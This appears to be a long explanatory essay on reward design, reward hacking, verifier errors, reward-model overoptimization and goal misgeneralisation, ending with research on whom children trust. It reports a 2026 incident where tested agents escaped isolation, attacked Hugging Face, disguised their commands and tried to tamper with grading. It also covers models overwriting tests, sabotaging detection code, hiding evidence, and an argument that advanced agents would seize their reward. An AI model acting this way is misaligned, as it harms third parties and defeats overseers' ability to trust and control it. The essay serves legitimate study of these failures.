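Language models usually receive curiosity as a bonus on top of a task reward. Ordinary training can settle too early on a few ways of solving problems, and the bonus encourages the model to try others. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward answers that the model itself considered unlikely. For an answer with T tokens, the bonus is:

B = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(oₜ)

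where π(oₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote at position t. This is nearly the opposite of Intuitor, which rewards confidence.

By itself, the bonus would reward gibberish, so Dai and colleagues limit it to a fraction of the reward for correctness. This keeps a surprising wrong answer from scoring higher than a right one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the bonus can't exceed 0.25. An unusual correct answer could then earn 1.25 and a familiar one 1.05, while an unusual wrong answer could earn −0.75 and a confident one −0.95.

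The method scored about 3 points higher than standard training on the AIME, or roughly one more problem. The researchers had first tried to reward rare kinds of answer by grouping and counting answers, but most fell into the same few groups. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate how often the model has reasoned similarly, and reports better results than strong existing methods.

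Dai and colleagues' method still uses an answer key to determine which answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues combined a curiosity bonus with their reward for consistent reasoning, which needs no answer key. Their bonus keeps the model's answers varied enough to compare, but it can't show which are correct.

### What is worth finding out

Curiosity can guide an agent's exploration, and learning progress can make its model of the world more accurate, both of which may help with a later task. Pathak and colleagues found that agents that had explored one maze for a curiosity reward learned to reach a goal in another maze faster than agents that started from scratch.

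But neither reward measures whether a result is worth having. An agent rewarded for learning how fires spread could learn quickly by starting fires. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that even when such methods have no fixed task, engineers still design the signal that defines what counts as progress.

One reply is that human curiosity serves no fixed goal either. Pathak and colleagues mention a three-year-old who easily keeps herself busy on a playground, though a degree or a job is too distant to be a reward for her. Schmidhuber remembers grinning in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling. Hou and colleagues cite research finding that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore.

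These examples show that people can learn a great deal without a fixed goal. But people also have motives other than curiosity, so the examples don't show that people could learn what is good from curiosity alone. A child who is curious about a hot stove feels pain if she touches it, and usually has a parent nearby to pull her away. An agent rewarded only for learning would treat a burn as one more informative observation.

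Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that come from outside, and he combines the curiosity reward with an external one. He assumes that understanding the world better can only help with those problems, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might harm the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent could keep jumping over the skull without lasting harm because dying only meant starting the game again.

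## The 2026 Hugging Face incident, where agents went after the scorer

The agents in those games could not access the program that counted their points. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to find out how their scorer worked.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, both from August 2026, describe what happened. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it provided free use of a model and could remove confidential details from the report.

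### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Retrieving the flag is a proxy for the intended result, which is a working attack that uses the named flaw.

Some of the flaws cannot be used this way. METR reports that the test's creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. The instructions allowed agents to use only the named flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. An agent with an impossible task could therefore follow the instructions and fail, or look for another way to pass. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

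OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in environments meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Some agents found they could leave messages for others in a shared software service, and some reached the internet through it. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They entered parts of the company's internal systems and copied private code before it shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week later.

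About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to get past this check, which METR understands OpenAI had never implemented.

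The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the records of their own actions, and interfere with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Many agents were trying to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer reached its decisions.

METR had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive they expressed. The model labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

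OpenAI's report instead says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation in July. The two motives overlap, since the record of an earlier run could contain a solution and show what the scorer accepted. METR's explanation fits the agents' situation better, because many of them had concluded that their tasks had no solution to copy. But METR had no time to check the labels in detail. It also used GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, the same model that had powered some of the attackers. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

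The agents' messages and most of their actions are on record, and they show that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. METR found a handful of agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did. The agents' main motive is inferred from their written reasoning, which may not fully reveal what produced their behaviour.

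### Cheating that training had rewarded

ExploitGym was a test, so its scores were not used to train the agents. OpenAI therefore looked for the origin of the behaviour in the models' earlier training.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original and copied it exactly, and training rewarded the copy. In another task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time from there, which training also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

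Broken tasks are especially likely to teach cheating. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an impossible task with a pass-or-fail reward. It fails honestly on seven and cheats on one, which receives a score of 1. GRPO then makes cheating more likely and honest attempts less likely. If the model never cheats, every attempt gets the same score and it learns nothing, so the task can teach it only to cheat. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it difficult to catch them all.

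Only OpenAI has given this explanation of where the behaviour came from, because METR's investigation did not cover training. The explanation is plausible, but a habit becoming more common during training does not prove that the habit caused the attack.

### How an agent can change its own reward

A reward function is usually a program, and an agent that can change that program or its inputs can raise the reward without achieving the intended result.

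*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers want done, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. An agent can tamper with either the reward function or its inputs. Interfering with ExploitGym's grading program would alter the function, while faking a transcript for the scorer to read would alter the inputs. Submitting a computed flag would be reward hacking without tampering, because the scorer would be working as OpenAI had built it.

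The agents had some success at faking transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which an agent had disguised what one of its commands did. All of these cases were small experiments. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR's transcripts came from different logs.

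Everitt and colleagues use the example of an agent that pushes objects around a grid. It earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock. Suppose there are one diamond and three rocks, and the program stores the points for a rock as a number, w:

reward = diamonds + w × rocks, with w = −1

Without changing w, the agent does best by moving only the diamond into the goal area, for a reward of 1. If it can change w to +1, it can push everything into the goal area and receive 4, but the original rule would score that result −2.

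The paper calls tampering an *instrumental goal*, a means of getting reward, when the agent can tamper and doing so raises its observed reward. Both conditions hold in the example. One remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function. The plan to change w and collect the rocks would then score −2, so the agent would have no reason to choose it. But this works only for an agent that plans with an explicit reward function. A language model trained with GRPO doesn't have to contain one, since the reward function runs outside it.

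The analysis assumes that the agent maximises its observed reward and acts in the same environment where that reward is computed. It covers only whether the reward process encourages the right behaviour, not whether training could produce an agent with some other goal.

### Two explanations for the same reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent that has to work out what its rewards mean can never separate the reward from what the reward refers to. If people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can prove it wrong.

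Suppose a cleaning robot receives a high reward whenever the floor is clean. The reward could depend on the floor itself or on the number a computer records after checking the floor. Both explanations fit everything the robot has seen, because a clean floor has always produced a high number. The robot could find out which is correct only by changing the number without cleaning the floor.

With some invented figures, it is easy to see why a robot might try this. Suppose cleaning earns 0.8 a day, and the highest number the computer can record is 1. Over 1,000 days, honest cleaning earns 800. If the robot tampers for one day and the reward really depends on the floor, it loses 0.8 and can go back to cleaning. If the reward depends on the number, it can tamper every day and earn 200 more than by cleaning. With p as the probability that the reward depends on the number, the experiment is worthwhile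 when:

200p > 0.8(1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above about 0.4%. And because the robot does in fact receive the recorded number, the experiment would succeed.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for its reward.
- It plans ahead and understands when an experiment is worth its cost.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
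- Testing the two explanations costs little.
- Some sequence of actions available to the agent can reach the reward mechanism.
- The agent can outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival, since people could interfere with its reward. The July incident makes the assumption that an agent could reach its reward mechanism more plausible, because supposedly isolated agents reached another company's systems. The assumption that an agent would give up little reward by tampering looks weaker outside the example, because a robot caught tampering may be switched off and then lose far more than one day's reward.

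### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Both papers treat the agent as trying to maximise reward. Alex Turner disputed this in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. Training uses the reward to change the policy, but the policy may never observe it. The thermostat that learned to heat a cold room, for instance, has a rule about temperatures, not rewards. On this view, a trained system acts on whatever habits the reward has strengthened, which may or may not include an interest in its score.

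This weakens the claim that every capable agent will tamper, but it does not make tampering unlikely, because training strengthens any habit that earns reward, including looking for the grader.

The July agents reasoned at length about the scorer even though the score would not train them, so something in their training had made graders important to their decisions. But some put helping other agents ahead of their own scores, and ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks because the results would be useful to others. One agent with a large remaining budget ended its run early after others urged it to. It had reasoned that its chance of success might already be near zero, so it was giving up little, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate using an official tool, and believes that this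 habit carried over to the message board. A mixture of trained habits therefore explains the incident better than a single desire for reward.

### Models that can overwrite their evaluator

Smaller experiments have given models direct access to the program that grades them. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which models could overwrite the tests for their code. Hacking took hold in two of eight models trained only with reinforcement learning, and in two of six that had first been primed with supervised training. At its peak, it appeared in 80 to 90% of attempts. In another experiment, the language model Phi-4-mini ended up hacking its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of problems. Its early hacks failed and became less common before it found one that worked.

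Most of the models in the first experiment did not learn to hack, even though they had access to the tests. One likely reason is that a model has to try overwriting the tests before training can reward it for doing so. That might still happen in a longer run or with a more inventive model, so good behavior over a few hundred steps doesn't show that a model is safe.

### When cheating spreads to other misconduct

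Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) tested whether a model that cheats at programming also misbehaves elsewhere. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, partly by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be cheated in these ways.

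The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost every time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. A plausible explanation is that a model with permission to cheat learns only how to pass the tests, without the general habit of breaking rules that comes from cheating against its instructions. The experiment shows that cheating can lead to wider misconduct, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training,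 because the researchers had taught the model about the cheats beforehand.

OpenAI's agents also combined cheating with deception and unauthorised communication. This is weaker evidence that cheating spreads to other misbehaviour, because OpenAI found that its training had sometimes directly rewarded improvised communication and attacks on infrastructure.

Instructions also matter after training. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions OpenAI uses in its products. The agents in the original test also had instructions about what not to do, so prohibitions are not always enough.

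### Measuring a model that cheats

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, before the attack, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

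| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three resulting estimates robust.

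METR did find some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. OpenAI avoids training directly on its models' written reasoning, so that they have less incentive to hide their intentions there. But METR warned that if a later model appeared to cheat much less, it might simply have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI had shared, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

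## Why a reward comes apart from the success it stands for

Many of the failures in the earlier sections began with a verifier that was sometimes wrong. The harm from these errors depends mainly on whether they are random or follow a pattern the model can learn to produce.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, whatever else the answer contains. On average:

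- a right answer earns 1 − b
- a wrong answer earns a
- the difference is 1 − a − b

A verifier that scores accepted answers 1 and rejected answers 0 can make random errors, accepting a fraction a of wrong answers and rejecting a fraction b of right ones. Right answers then score 1 − b on average and wrong ones score a, a difference of 1 − a − b. With a perfect verifier, the difference would be 1. GRPO subtracts the same group average from every score, which leaves the difference unchanged, so random errors multiply the learning signal by 1 − a − b. For example, if the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the signal has 70% of its full strength.

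A reward can steer training towards right answers even when most rewarded answers are wrong, if each right answer is more likely to earn it than each wrong one. For example, a reward might go to 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. On a hard question where one answer in ten is right, 8% of all answers are then right and rewarded, while 9% are wrong and rewarded. But each right answer is still eight times as likely to be rewarded as each wrong one.

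*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of GRPO to work out what this factor implies. In that model, wrong answers take over if the factor is negative, and the AI drifts if it is zero. If it is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and the verifier's errors affect only how fast this happens. Late in training, for example, doubling the training time cuts the remaining share of wrong answers to a quarter if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only to a half if it sometimes does.

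Real training does not follow the model exactly. In the programming experiment in the section on Absolute Zero, both noisy runs had a factor of 0.3, but they ended at different scores, both below the run with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi point out that real runs have a fixed length and often penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point. Either can turn slower learning into a lower final score.

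### Reversing the reward on 40% of questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With 40% of the problems reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. At 50%, where right and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, training failed.

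At 40%, the factor is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a signal one-fifth as strong produced nearly the whole gain. The researchers suspected that many wrong answers still contained useful reasoning. To test this, they rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model kept revisiting its own reasoning until it ran out of space. Much of the gain therefore came from abilities that Qwen already had, which makes the experiment weaker evidence that models can learn something new from a noisy reward.

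Other models are less tolerant of errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in the same study when rewards were reversed on 30% of problems, although a factor of 0.4 should only slow learning. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a milder effect on that model, whose best score was 0.643 at a 20% error rate and 0.658 without errors. But it used only one run per error rate, and final scores were well below the peaks even with clean rewards.

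The effect of errors also depends on how they fall within a group. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, reversing 10% of single answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by at most 2. Lv and colleagues had reversed whole questions because they expected reversals of single answers to have little effect. Single reversals probably do more harm because of groups in which the model gets all eight answers right. Reversing all eight scores leaves them equal, so the model learns nothing from the group, but reversing one gives that right answer an advantage of −0.875, which trains the model against it.

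Wrong answer keys are more harmful than random reversals. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested labels taken from a model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy over five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Training only on wrong labels gave worse results than rewarding the correct format and ignoring the answer. These labels reinforce mistakes the model already tends to make, but the mistakes differ from question to question, so the model can't learn one habit that earns the reward everywhere.

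### Errors the model can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a habit exists. The models had to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose exact answers a program can always compute. The researchers built flaws into the verifier and used the exact answers to measure true accuracy. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each of two models solved on the first attempt.

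| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
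| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Random errors lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by a few points at most, but rewarding the single word "python" nearly destroyed its ability to add. The model began to write code and, since it couldn't run the code, made up the output. In one case it gave −33.054 for the sum above, which is 79.637. Rewarding "Certainly" did less harm because the model could put the word in front of an ordinary solution. Once every answer contained the word, all the scores were equal and learning stopped, but the model kept the arithmetic it had learned.

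To predict which triggers cause collapse, the researchers calculated each one's *conditional advantage*. If S is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage an answer would receive from a perfect verifier, then:

C = (1/|S|) Σ A*, summed over the answers in S

C is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than the model's other answers to the same questions. The researchers then trained separate models, each with a different three-word phrase as its trigger. Four of these models show how C combines with the phrase's initial frequency.

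| Phrase | Answers containing it at first, % | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage. But "reason step by" was common enough for training to reinforce it, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and disappeared as the model improved.

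A trigger also has to work reliably for models to exploit it. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. When it earned the reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. A plausible explanation is that solving the arithmetic becomes the better strategy once the model's accuracy exceeds the trigger's success rate, and the model takes much longer to reach 80% accuracy than 50%.

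False negatives were less dangerous than false positives, even when they followed a pattern. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first almost nothing earned a reward. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to produce odd repetitions that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

The verifier's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepts near misses on only one side of the right answer makes fewer errors than one that accepts them on both sides, but training with it led to lower accuracy, probably because the model learned to aim too high or too low. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the verifier that ruined the other models did not harm it.

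Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step largely fixed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work. These experiments use one kind of arithmetic problem and flaws chosen by the researchers, and real verifiers may have several weaknesses that interact.

### Exploitability and error rates

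Gupta and Joshi's survey, *Checking the Checkers*, applies the same distinction to 58 studies. Its main finding is that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. Papers that call imperfect verifiers good enough therefore only appear to conflict with papers that call noisy data destructive, because they studied different kinds of error. The finding also fits the MBPP experiment described earlier, in which the model did not learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

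Error rates still matter. In one surveyed study, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But accuracy measured beforehand only roughly predicts the result of training. A mathematics verifier that was far more accurate than another on a fixed set of answers raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

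The survey also finds that programs that match answers err mostly by rejecting right ones, while language models used as judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers the programs accept are right, but they reject 7 to 14% of right answers. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65%. One language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500. Replacing a strict program with a lenient judge can therefore swap a fairly harmless error for a dangerous one, if the model can learn which wrong answers the judge accepts.

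The conclusion is well supported for small Qwen models doing mathematics, and is a reasonable guess for other models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run. The survey found no training experiments on verifiers for long tasks in which an agent uses tools, the setting of the Hugging Face incident. Its distinction between random and systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues' controlled study.

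### When one reward can safely replace another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call two reward functions *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another on one function but lower on the other. If no such pair of policies exists, switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

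Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. One proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, and another counts only the attic.

| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Attic and bedroom count | Only the attic counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
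| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because cleaning just the attic scores higher on it than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the true reward is lower. The attic-and-bedroom proxy never reverses the true reward's order of two rows. It creates some ties, such as the one between cleaning just the attic and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, and breaks some ties in the true reward, such as the one between cleaning just the kitchen and cleaning just the bedroom.

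This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the bedroom and kitchen on nine days out of ten and does nothing on the tenth. Its average true reward is 1.8 and its average proxy reward is 0.9. A robot that always cleans the attic gets 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower.

The same trick works whenever two policies tie on the proxy but differ in true reward. Mixing a little of a policy with a lower proxy score into the better policy pushes its proxy score below the other's, while its true reward stays higher. If no policy scores below the tie, mixing a little of a higher-scoring policy into the worse one also makes the proxy rank the two in the wrong order. The same reasoning applies to policies that tie on the true reward but not on the proxy. Only two kinds of proxy avoid these reversals. One ranks every policy exactly as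 the true reward does, and the other gives every policy the same score, so an agent can't learn anything from it.

Skalse and colleagues prove this theorem for any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which roughly means that the agent can adjust all its action probabilities slightly in any direction. For agents that choose afresh at each step, the proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, because that set also contains an open set.

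Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps. Skalse and colleagues state in their second theorem that a finite list always allows a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as in the table. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if the policies vary along only one dimension. For example, with just two policies of different true value, any proxy that isn't constant must rank them either correctly or in reverse. The theorem also guarantees only that a safe proxy exists. A designer could still easily choose an unsafe one, as the attic-only column shows.

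*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for simulators. Even with the right reward, a simulator that mispredicts the consequences of actions will generally rank some policies in the wrong order. Here, a finite list of policies does not guarantee a safe alternative.

A proxy is hackable under the definition used in these theorems if it reverses the correct ranking of even one pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. The definition also includes harmless cases, such as a robot rewarded for clean dishes that would earn less by solving climate change. The theorems therefore support only part of Byrnes's argument against rewards built from measurements. They show that almost any such reward will rank some policies wrongly, but not that a powerful agent trained on it will do something dangerous.

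### How far to push a proxy

A proxy can be hackable and still be useful for a while, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how long in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model to supply the "gold" score instead. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

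The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one, the gold score followed these curves:

- choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

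The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives a gold score that rises to 1 at d = 2, falls to 0.75 at d = 3, and returns to zero at d = 4. Choosing the best of four answers corresponds to a d of about 0.8, and choosing the best of 1,000 to about 2.4. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

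Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its original policy had much the same effect as stopping early.

Random error alone can't explain the fall in the true score. Under Gao and colleagues' assumptions, if the proxy were the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, the true score would keep rising, on average half as much as the proxy. For the true score to fall, the proxy must have other kinds of error, such as errors that grow as the policy behaves in less familiar ways or learns to do what the proxy overrates.

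Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score of a model trained on medical rubrics reached 31.2% at around step 240, then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The true score of a model trained on science rubrics fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

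There is still no general rule for predicting where the true score peaks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier studies often took the proxy as given and did not examine how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Engineers can stop at the peak only if they can measure the true score, and without human references they may have no way to do so.

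### A correct reward that teaches the wrong goal

Even a flawless reward doesn't determine what an agent learns to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded it for getting the coin, which was the intended result, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

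When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned something like "go to the end" instead of "get the coin". This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones was different because its skill failed.

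A better verifier can't fix this, because the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates were already zero and the learning signal was at full strength. In every training level, an agent heading for the coin and an agent heading for the end would both have collected the coin and earned the same reward, so training didn't favour either rule. The difference appeared only in the new levels, where the agent that ran to the end missed both the coin and the reward. In reward hacking, by contrast, an agent earns the reward without achieving the intended goal.

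When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. They knew which coincidence to break, which is easy to see in a game with one coin. But if a language model trains only on problems where the true answer matches the one its grader expects, it could learn to aim for either, and we couldn't tell which from its scores on those problems.

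## How people learn what is true and what is good

A child learning to talk faces much the same problem as the agent in CoinRun. When a parent points at a running brown dog and says "dog", the word could mean the animal, its colour or the way it is moving. Smiles, food, scolding and pain work like rewards and penalties, since they change how a child behaves. But nobody scores most of a child's beliefs, and a child who could learn only by trial and error that some mushrooms are poisonous might die. Children learn such things by believing other people, so they need some way of deciding whom to believe.

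### Whom children believe

*Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with 119 preschool children. In one, two people named familiar objects, and one of them kept making mistakes like calling a ball a shoe. The two then gave conflicting names for objects the child had never seen. Four-year-olds expected the accurate speaker to be right again, and they asked for and accepted that speaker's names. Three-year-olds showed no preference, but in another experiment they trusted a speaker who knew the names over one who didn't.

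Children show this ability at different ages depending on the task. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) made the task easier by keeping the two speakers in the same places, repeating what they said and adding a fourth familiar object. Corriveau and Harris (2009) report in *Choosing your informant* that three-year-olds could then track accuracy too. Koenig and Harris thought the younger children had struggled because three-year-olds have trouble understanding that someone can believe something false.

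The children could not check the new names. They could only judge each speaker by the words they already knew. Those words served as a small answer key, but the children had learned them from other people too.

This strategy doesn't work with a stranger talking about an unfamiliar subject. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, gave 225 children aged 4 to 11 a choice between a speaker whose statements had to be true, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur", and one whose statements might be false, such as "a dibleur is a bird". Even four-year-olds preferred the more informative speaker, unless her claims were clearly wrong. Guessing that someone with more to say knows more is sensible, but a fluent liar would also benefit from that guess.

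Children use other cues as well. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) found that four- and five-year-olds preferred confident speakers to hesitant ones. When the hesitant speaker had been more accurate, older children were more likely to choose that speaker. But according to *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, preschoolers also consider a speaker's attractiveness and group membership, which are poor guides to the truth.

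Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. A speaker may be mistaken or may gain from deceiving the listener, so the listener has to judge both competence and honesty. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide because everyone is keeping watch. The studies they review suggest that vigilance starts early. At 16 months, infants notice when someone misuses a familiar word, and two-year-olds often contradict statements they think are false. By four, children can predict that a dishonest person will give false information.

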